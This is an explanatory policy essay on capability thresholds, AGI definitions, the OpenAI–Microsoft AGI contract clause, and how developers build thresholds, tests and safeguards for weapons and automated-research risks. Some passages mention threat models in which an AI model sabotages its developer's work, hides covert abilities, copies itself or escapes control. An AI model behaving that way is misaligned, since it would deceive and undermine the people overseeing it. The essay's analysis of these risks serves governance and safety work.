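# Do AGI and Capability Thresholds Help or Hurt Preparedness for Advanced AI?

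## Two ways to prepare for AI whose abilities are still unknown

Preparedness for advanced AI means having safeguards ready before AI systems gain abilities that could cause severe harm, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as filters that block dangerous requests, security that stops thieves from copying a model, or a delayed release. AI developers and lawmakers have mostly prepared by choosing a level that AI might reach and setting duties that apply at that level. Practitioners of strategic foresight, an older discipline, prepare for several possible futures at once and revise their plans as evidence arrives.

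For both groups, the difficulty is that safeguards take time to build and nobody knows when dangerous abilities will appear or in what order. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warned in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that addressing weapons and cyber risks before a release may take significant resources and lead time. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to hire heavily in security and related teams to have a reasonable chance of finishing one set of protections in time. He also judged that the best models of the day probably could not yet add much to the number of people able to deploy catastrophic weapons. Less than two years later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed filters and security controls against that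 danger as protections the company already had and would maintain.

Governments also face a timing problem, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait.

### A tripwire and a set of futures

In Karnofsky's main example of the first approach, a developer promises that if one of its models can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers will not be able to get that help from it easily. The developer tests its models for this ability. Once a model has it, the developer may release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot meet either condition, it must hold the model back, and it probably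 has to pause further development as the warning signs build up.

The promise's appeal is partly political, because people who expect the ability next year and people who think it will never arrive can both sign it. The first group expects real protections, while the second expects little beyond the cost of testing. The promise also helps with planning, since a company that expects the dangerous ability in a certain number of years knows when its safeguards must be ready and can staff its teams accordingly.

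For the second approach, imagine a public health agency worried about the same weapon. Its planners write several accounts of the next five years instead of picking a level of AI ability at which to act. In one, AI gives novices serious help within months. In another, it remains a research aid that only experts can use well. In a third, the help comes from models that anyone can download, so no company can switch it off. The planners then ask in which of these futures each budget item would be worth having. Faster detection of outbreaks looks useful in all of them. An agreement with one AI company about its filters looks good in the first and nearly worthless in the third. The planners also list events that would suggest one account is coming true, check for them every six months, and change the plan when the results change.

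The appeal of the agency's plan is that the agency can start work before anyone has shown that AI is dangerous, but the plan doesn't force anyone to do anything. The developer's promise, by contrast, may require nothing for years, but then it obliges the developer to do something expensive.

Organisations can combine the two. Anthropic's current policy contains capability thresholds, but the company also commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. These scheduled reports are only one part of foresight, because they mainly assess models that already exist. Reviews can also be too frequent. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval for its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, after finding that its teams had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones under the shorter interval.

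### The basic terms, and two meanings of "AGI threshold"

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are specified levels of AI ability that call for some action. Contracts and laws can contain them too. An if-then commitment ties a threshold to a safeguard. In Karnofsky's example, if a model can do X, the developer will have Y in place.

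Someone still has to formally decide that a model can do X. This decision, called the determination, is separate from the model crossing the threshold. A model might have an ability for months before its developer tests for it, or before the people in charge accept the test results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the reports that discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds. In 2025, how developers in general should make determinations was still an open question for the Frontier Model Forum.

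In foresight, a scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan. It is not a prediction, and the health agency doesn't have to think any of its scenarios is likely in detail. A signpost is an observable sign that a planning assumption is failing or that a scenario is becoming more likely. The same test result can serve as a signpost or as evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a model starts to outperform specialists at diagnosing failed laboratory experiments. This gives the agency's planners a reason to take one scenario more seriously, and it may also be a reason for a developer to stop a launch if the developer has made an if-then commitment that covers this ability.

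Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions for 69 terms for advanced AI. A contract can impose a duty that takes effect when AGI is reached, as one between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft did.

Most safety frameworks work differently. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common dangers were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" level in biology and chemistry at giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Even the "AGI Readiness Policy" of the coding company Magic listed four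 specific dangers: the three common ones and a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

The phrase "AGI threshold" can mean a single point of general ability or, loosely, a set of levels for particular dangers. A model could cross one without crossing the other. If it gave a novice real help with a pathogen but still failed at ordinary office work, it would trigger a duty tied to biological weapons but not one tied to AGI. The closest thing to a general threshold in the frameworks is the automated research threshold, the level at which AI replaces a developer's researchers or greatly speeds up AI progress. Even this threshold covers only one line of work, and developers watch it mainly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

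### From one company's policy to state law

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it reached the next capability level without adequate protections.

The idea spread through diplomacy when the British and South Korean governments announced, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks of their own before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company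 agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Four more companies joined later.

METR's earlier edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by March 2025, and the December edition lists the same twelve. METR's index of the published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had not produced a framework, including Zhipu and the French company Mistral AI.

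Lawmakers then began to require what companies had volunteered. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk in *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Illinois enacted its own law on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that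 aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois bill went further by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

In California, developers still choose their own thresholds. The state can hold a company to its framework, but the company decides much of what the framework contains. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' decision to begin with transparency, arguing that detailed rules could not keep up with AI. But this flexibility also lets a company weaken its commitments without any change in the law. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, and the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause.

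### Four tests for comparing the approaches

Lead time is the time between a warning and when a safeguard is needed. A threshold that takes effect only once the dangerous ability is clearly present leaves no lead time, so Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that the ability is fairly near. The health agency could begin years earlier, if someone will fund work on a danger that may never arrive. Judged by lead time, the better approach is the one that gets more safeguards finished before people need them.

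Any warning system can also miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model can do both. They can overlook a small model with harmful abilities and swamp evaluators with large models that are harmless. Direct tests of ability go wrong too. A model that seems weak may do much better with different prompts or better tools, and one that seems strong may have memorised similar questions. In foresight, a missed alarm is a future that the planners never wrote down, and a false alarm is money spent preparing for one that never came. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Needless filters annoy customers and slow down researchers, but that is much less serious than an unguarded model helping someone start an epidemic.

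The third test is how vulnerable an approach is to goalpost disputes, which are disagreements over what a threshold means, whether a model has crossed it, or whether someone moved it to avoid the consequences. The Seoul signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but company frameworks have fallen well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve frameworks, puts the median score at about 18 percent, and finds commitments so vague that outsiders have trouble telling whether companies kept them.

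But there can be good reasons to move a threshold. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", at first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a revision alone whether it was made to correct the threshold or to avoid its consequences. Foresight should cause fewer of these disputes because everyone expects the plan to change, but that also makes it hard to show that a planner has broken a plan.

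The last test is whether an approach can make a company or an agency do something burdensome that it would rather not do. Voluntary frameworks do poorly on this test. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Strict promises can even backfire, because a developer that must pause after crossing a threshold has a motive not to declare that it has crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for the rewrite.

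Laws add modest penalties. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. That sum alone seems unlikely to determine whether a company holds back a valuable model. A scenario plan carries no penalty. An agency that ignores its own signposts breaks no promise unless a legislature or board has attached a duty to them, which would make them thresholds.

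## AGI as a trigger in contracts

Private contracts can attach far more money to a threshold than California or New York can. From 2019 until 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company by October 2025, when Fortune (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion. OpenAI never formally declared AGI under the contract, but the possibility that it would remained an issue in the two companies' negotiations for years.

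### The 2019 terms and the board's power

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected this and later public wordings of the arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*, OpenAI's non-profit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and OpenAI excluded any such system from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

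The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles, has almost the same wording but refers to "systems". On a literal reading, several specialised programs could together meet the charter's definition, while the contract required one system that could do most valuable work by itself.

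A declaration would have given OpenAI sole control of what might be the most valuable product it ever made. Microsoft would have kept the older models. It also had little chance to hedge, because the contract restricted it from developing AGI on its own, according to Jin (2025), in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence*. (The ban may have been narrower than that. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, describes it as a bar on building AGI with OpenAI's research.)

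Much therefore depended on a phrase that nobody knew how to measure. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. It could include plumbing and nursing or only work done at a computer, and the humans used for comparison could be average workers or the best in each trade. A board that wanted to declare AGI could pick the easier reading each time. Journalists' summaries also strayed from the original wording. Fortune described OpenAI's public definition as covering most valuable "cognitive" tasks, done as well as a human or better, which is an easier test because it leaves out physical work and only requires a system to match humans, not outperform them.

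Some Microsoft executives objected in 2019 that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. Jin reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, accepted it anyway because Microsoft was so far behind on AI. Even an unenforceable clause can be useful in a negotiation. Neither company could know how a court would treat a declaration of AGI, and Microsoft had much more to lose if the court upheld one. Fortune reports that OpenAI's power to decide was seen as possible leverage over Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

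### The reported $100 billion test

OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test for AGI in a 2023 agreement. The technology news site The Information revealed the test in December 2024, in a report that Willison quotes. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" all the profit that its first investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion.

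According to The Information, the 2023 agreement tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion. People often repeat this as a rule that the money had to be earned, but a system might have that ability long before anyone has earned the sum. The evidence is second-hand, since The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. The contract released at the Musk trial cannot confirm the test because it is four years older than the 2023 agreement.

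Accounts also differ on how the profit test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says a system had to meet the profit test as well as outperform people at most valuable work. Ticong says Microsoft was at risk if either OpenAI declared AGI or the technology reached a set level of profitability. The profit test protected Microsoft against an early declaration if OpenAI had to meet both conditions, but added to Microsoft's risk if either was enough.

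The first reading fits The Information's "only when" and makes more commercial sense. OpenAI capped what its early investors could earn, and $100 billion was the most they could receive under those caps. The test would therefore have let OpenAI withdraw its best technology only once that technology could earn enough to pay the investors everything they were due. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. This made an early declaration of AGI much harder to justify.

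This test was at least expressed in dollars, but the companies could have argued at length over forecasts of what a system could earn, which depend on prices, competitors and the cost of computing. The test also had little to do with general intelligence. A narrow system that discovered profitable drugs might pass, and a very general one might fail because it faced cheap competition.

### What changed when a panel took over

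On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft ended OpenAI's sole power to decide whether it had reached AGI. Under the new terms, an independent expert panel would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. The terms also reduced what Microsoft could lose from such a declaration (OpenAI, 2025).

| Term | Without AGI | With AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Run through 2032 | Run through 2032 and include post-AGI models |
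| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Run through 2030 | End when the panel verifies AGI, if that is before 2030 |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Continue | End when the panel verifies AGI |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft and its Azure cloud service | Continue | End |
| Computing limit on AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | Applies | Ends when OpenAI declares AGI |

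Microsoft could no longer lose its rights to the models themselves, and it gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The research rights it could still lose excluded model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, all of which Microsoft kept.

The payments were now the largest sum that clearly depended on the panel. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's reported share at roughly 20 percent of revenue. At that rate, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $10 billion for every $50 billion it earned before verification. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to want the panel to verify AGI early, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to want it verified late, whatever either company believed about the technology.

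The panel corrected an obvious defect, since OpenAI had been the sole judge of a declaration it stood to gain from. Independent experts can also settle a technical question faster than a court. But when the terms appeared, Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use.

Suppose the panel has to judge a model that does most office tasks better than people but cannot stock a warehouse or manage a year-long project. The experts might agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because some count tasks while others count jobs or wages. More testing would not resolve that disagreement. Both companies could anticipate it, so they would have good reason to fight over who sat on the panel.

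Vague standards do work in other parts of the law. Courts apply "reasonable" every day, and people gradually learn from their rulings what it requires. The AGI panel would have had no past rulings to follow, and it would probably have sat only once or twice. Under the published terms, the panel could only verify a declaration OpenAI had already made, so Microsoft could not force a decision if OpenAI preferred to wait.

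### Two months from reaffirmation to removal

The new arrangement lasted six months. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, and the two companies issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal stood. They said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The companies did not publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell exactly what had stayed the same. A declaration of AGI would have had the same effects as in October.

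Two months later, on April 27, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical terms. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and stop early only if they reach a total cap. GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that the cap is $38 billion. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

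Neither company mentioned AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge concluded from the phrase about technological progress that the clause was no longer in effect. That is hard to dispute for the payments, but less certain for Microsoft's access to research methods, which the April terms do not address.

An AGI declaration would no longer affect the payments or the model licence. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early and in return got a cap on them, a final date and the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and got income that no announcement by OpenAI can cut off. Both companies could plan around fixed dates instead of guessing how a panel would interpret the contract.

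A non-profit board also lost the power it was given in 2019 to keep AGI out of a commercial licence. That power could have mattered a great deal if the board had thought wide commercial use was dangerous. The October 2025 terms had already given Microsoft rights to post-AGI models, subject only to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. But the publicly described terms never required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or have protections ready. They mostly settled who would own AGI and who would be paid for it, so their removal is weak evidence about thresholds that require safeguards.

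### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI also tied a safety promise to AGI. In its charter, it warned that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

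Because this trigger is a forecast, it could take effect well before anyone builds AGI, whereas the Microsoft clause could take effect only afterward. Two years might be enough to merge research teams or agree on joint safety tests.

The forecast is also much harder to check. OpenAI would have to conclude that a rival was close to AGI, that the rival had the right values and took safety seriously, and that its odds of success were better than even. The charter names no one else to judge whether these conditions are met, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to find that each is not. Under the Microsoft contract, by contrast, OpenAI stood to gain from finding that AGI had arrived.

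Microsoft could also bargain over its clause, and presumably sue over it, because it had signed a contract. The charter promise is meant to protect the public, which has no contract with OpenAI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out a new statement of the company's aims on April 26, 2026, the day before the Microsoft amendment. index.vn reports that the statement omits the promise to step aside but includes a pledge to be transparent about when and why the principles change. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by the promise.

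### Why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, argues that AGI has always been a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a specific milestone. Definitions differ on whether AI must match people or exceed them, and on whether it must do so at all tasks or only mental ones. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns skills outside its training data.

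The differences between these definitions hardly mattered when AGI was far off. But AI now exceeds experts at some tasks while failing at others that people find easier, so years may separate the first definition it meets from the last. If it had improved evenly across tasks, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner points out that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

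Toner's account helps explain the history of the Microsoft clause. In 2019 no system was close to meeting any definition of AGI, so the companies could sign a loose one with little risk. The loose definition became a problem once some people could plausibly argue that the systems met it. Toner recommends that anyone who expects a sudden change name the particular ability that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research. Safety frameworks already do something similar by setting levels for specific dangers.

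In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, no level of capability would have sudden effects, because businesses and governments take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, which had immediate and unmistakable strategic consequences. If a company announced that it had built AGI, other businesses would not know from this how to plan, and policymakers would not know which safety measures to adopt.

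This argument is weaker for abilities that do not need wide adoption. If AI could automate AI research, one company might use it to improve its own models quickly while the rest of the economy stayed the same. But Kapoor and Narayanan have a good case for a broad label such as AGI. The Microsoft contract attached an abrupt consequence to an event that might not otherwise have had one. OpenAI's payments would have stopped on the day a panel confirmed AGI, even though the model would have been no more capable than the day before.

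*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests how much the verdict on whether current systems are AGI depends on the definition. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on ranked levels of capability, a psychological profile of abilities, or how efficiently a system learns. The result was indeterminate under economic definitions, which require evidence that AI is replacing human labour. A sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts.

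OpenAI's contract defines AGI in economic terms, so on this analysis an honest panel in 2025 might have been unable to say whether AGI had been reached. One person chose and scored the definitions, and other scorers might place some of them differently. But whatever the scores, task performance, labour replacement and learning speed are different quantities, so measuring one better will not settle an argument about another.

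Aguilera Briones also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. The definition in the Microsoft clause was nearly the same as one OpenAI had published the year before the deal. OpenAI's board was responsible for certifying the result until 2025, and the two companies, which both had money at stake, could rewrite the terms whenever they agreed to.

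### Can a score settle it?

One reply is that AGI only needs a better definition. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, is the source of the psychological definition in the comparison above. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this in ten equally weighted areas based on a standard psychological model of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems and several kinds of memory. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored close to zero at storing new long-term memories.

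A contract could use such a test by naming the questions, the pass mark and a laboratory to run it. An outsider could then check the result. This would be a large improvement on "most economically valuable work". The parties would still bargain, but mostly before signing, when each knows less about which pass mark will favour it.

The total can mislead, however. A system with perfect marks in nine areas and zero in long-term memory would score 90 percent but still be unable to learn a job over several months. The equal weights are also a choice, and different weights would change which systems pass and when. A high score also doesn't show that a system outperforms people at paid work, which the Microsoft contract was supposed to measure. Hendrycks and his co-authors have shown that people can score AGI once they agree on a definition, but not that companies with opposing interests would agree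 on one.

Company acquisitions suggest that clear wording does not always prevent disputes. Buyers often hold back part of the price and pay it only if the business reaches a milestone, such as regulatory approval of a drug. In a 2009 case, the Delaware judge Travis Laster wrote that such a deal "often converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome". Johnson & Johnson, for example, promised up to $2.35 billion in milestone payments when it bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. The milestones were regulatory clearances and sales targets, which are much more concrete than AGI. The sellers still sued, and in 2024 a Delaware court found that the buyer had broken its promise to make a proper effort to reach them.

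Johnson & Johnson controlled the work on the robots and saved money if the milestones were missed. OpenAI also controlled its research, but it stood to gain from success. Even with a perfectly clear test, OpenAI could have chosen when to train and submit a model that would pass, for instance just before a large payment to Microsoft was due.

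## How a capability threshold is built

To set the thresholds in their safety frameworks, developers start with a harm and ask what a model would have to be able to do to make it much more likely. They write that ability down, choose tests for it, leave some margin for error, and decide which safeguards a model with that ability needs. OpenAI and Microsoft worked in the opposite order with AGI, starting with the label and then working out what should happen when it applied. Help with making known chemical or biological weapons is a useful case to follow because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for it.

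### From a feared attack to a written threshold

The first step is a threat model, an account of who could do what harm and how. Here the people of concern have some scientific training but no experience with weapons and no state support. They want to use a weapons agent that specialists already know how to make. The threat model is based on the assumptions that lack of skill is a large part of what stops them and that an AI model could supply that skill.

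OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five conditions. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be one that older tools could not cause, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

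Biological and chemical weapons meet all five conditions. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because a builder also needs fissile material and partly because nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the framework. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this approach covers only specific, named and measurable risks. That is a weakness, because a danger can be serious before anyone knows how to test for it.

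The next step is to identify the ability. Helping a novice work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing might matter, while reciting textbook biology doesn't change much. Developers also need a baseline to compare the help with. OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. The baseline needs to be fixed because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might find a small improvement every time and never reach the threshold, no matter how large the total improvement was.

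The written thresholds differ in substance, despite their similar wording. Anthropic describes a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's "High" level requires only "meaningful" help with creating a known threat. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to result in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

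A model that gave excellent laboratory advice but no useful help with spreading the product might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, because that affects the expected harm. None of the three companies puts a number on "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe scale" in the threshold itself.

### Tests, and a margin for what they miss

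Developers can't give novices a model and see whether they build a weapon, so they use substitute tests. OpenAI starts with automated tests and can compare the results with scores it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached the threshold. Its biological tests cover the whole process from the idea for a weapon to its release, including troubleshooting in the laboratory. If the results call for more evidence, OpenAI can commission "deep dives", such as attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model or studies in a working laboratory.

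Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. A commercial model may refuse to give an answer that a determined attacker could still get out of it. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that almost never refuses, on its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared addressed how to draw out a model's full ability.

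In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that tests written in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The drawback is that an argument is much harder for outsiders to check than a score against a pass mark, especially when the results are ambiguous.

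Developers also need a safety buffer, because models improve between tests. Suppose a company tests each time its "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) has grown fourfold. A model could fall just short of the dangerous level at one test and reach it soon afterwards, long before the next test. The company therefore has to set its warning level at least a fourfold increase in effective compute before the dangerous level, plus some allowance for errors in the test.

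Anthropic's original policy used a sixfold buffer. The company dropped the figure in 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to set the buffer's size with confidence. Google DeepMind keeps a buffer but doesn't specify its size. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or move an alert threshold if progress speeds up. It may also move the threshold if a model reaches it but turns out to be far from the dangerous level. That is sensible if the first estimate was too cautious, but it leaves the size of the buffer to the company's judgement.

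### Safeguards without a fixed standard

A novice could get the dangerous help by asking the company's product or by using a stolen copy of the model, so the safeguards have to address both routes. Anthropic uses filters that detect dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users such as researchers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls on the model. OpenAI requires protections against misuse before it releases a model at the High level, and suitable security during development. Google DeepMind recommends security somewhat above the second level on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, with additional protections against insiders and well-funded criminals.

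OpenAI says these protections must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the company for stating no level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. The same criticism could apply to Anthropic, which recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that novices will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's early policies were more specific and attached lists of controls to numbered "AI Safety Levels". The company found such lists too rigid for abilities that no model yet had, and now prefers to argue its case. For example, its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about the danger that a model might sabotage its developer's work on eight claims, one of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Readers can dispute any of these claims, which makes the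 argument more useful than a bare assurance, but they have no list of controls to check the company against.

### The three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Dangers with thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and loss of control |
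| Levels | One for each danger | High and Critical | Critical, with a lower "tracked" level for some dangers |
| Main requirement | The company's own planned protections, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A review of the remaining risk before release, with a detailed safety argument at the critical level |
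| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |

The companies also add higher or lower levels. OpenAI's Critical level is above the novice threshold and covers a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without a person. Anthropic has a comparable threshold for novel weapons, based on whether a model could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred leading ones. Google DeepMind added a lower level in 2026 for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

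The word "Critical" can therefore mislead anyone who compares the frameworks. Google DeepMind's critical level for weapons resembles OpenAI's High level, while OpenAI's Critical level describes a much more advanced ability. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards that ability would need, and its framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified them.

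All three companies make their own determinations, but they differ in how much they reveal about the process. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's testing work may be changing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report, disputed by OpenAI, that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July.

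Anthropic must get approval from its board and a separate body of trustees if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. It must also bring in an outside reviewer when a risk report covers a model past its automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Google DeepMind says far less about this kind of oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the 2026 update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin.

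OpenAI wrote its version when it believed that none of its models could yet pose severe risks. By September 2026 that had changed, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. In May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) explained how it complies with new laws, it had kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. A month later, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety arguments it wants before training runs continue.

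Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Both plans go beyond the original idea of checking a finished model before release.

### The trouble with defining automated research

Thresholds for automated AI research have been harder to write than thresholds for weapons. A weapons threshold concerns what one person can do with a model, while an automated research threshold concerns how fast a whole company or field progresses.

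OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. At that speed, a generational step such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 would take about four weeks.

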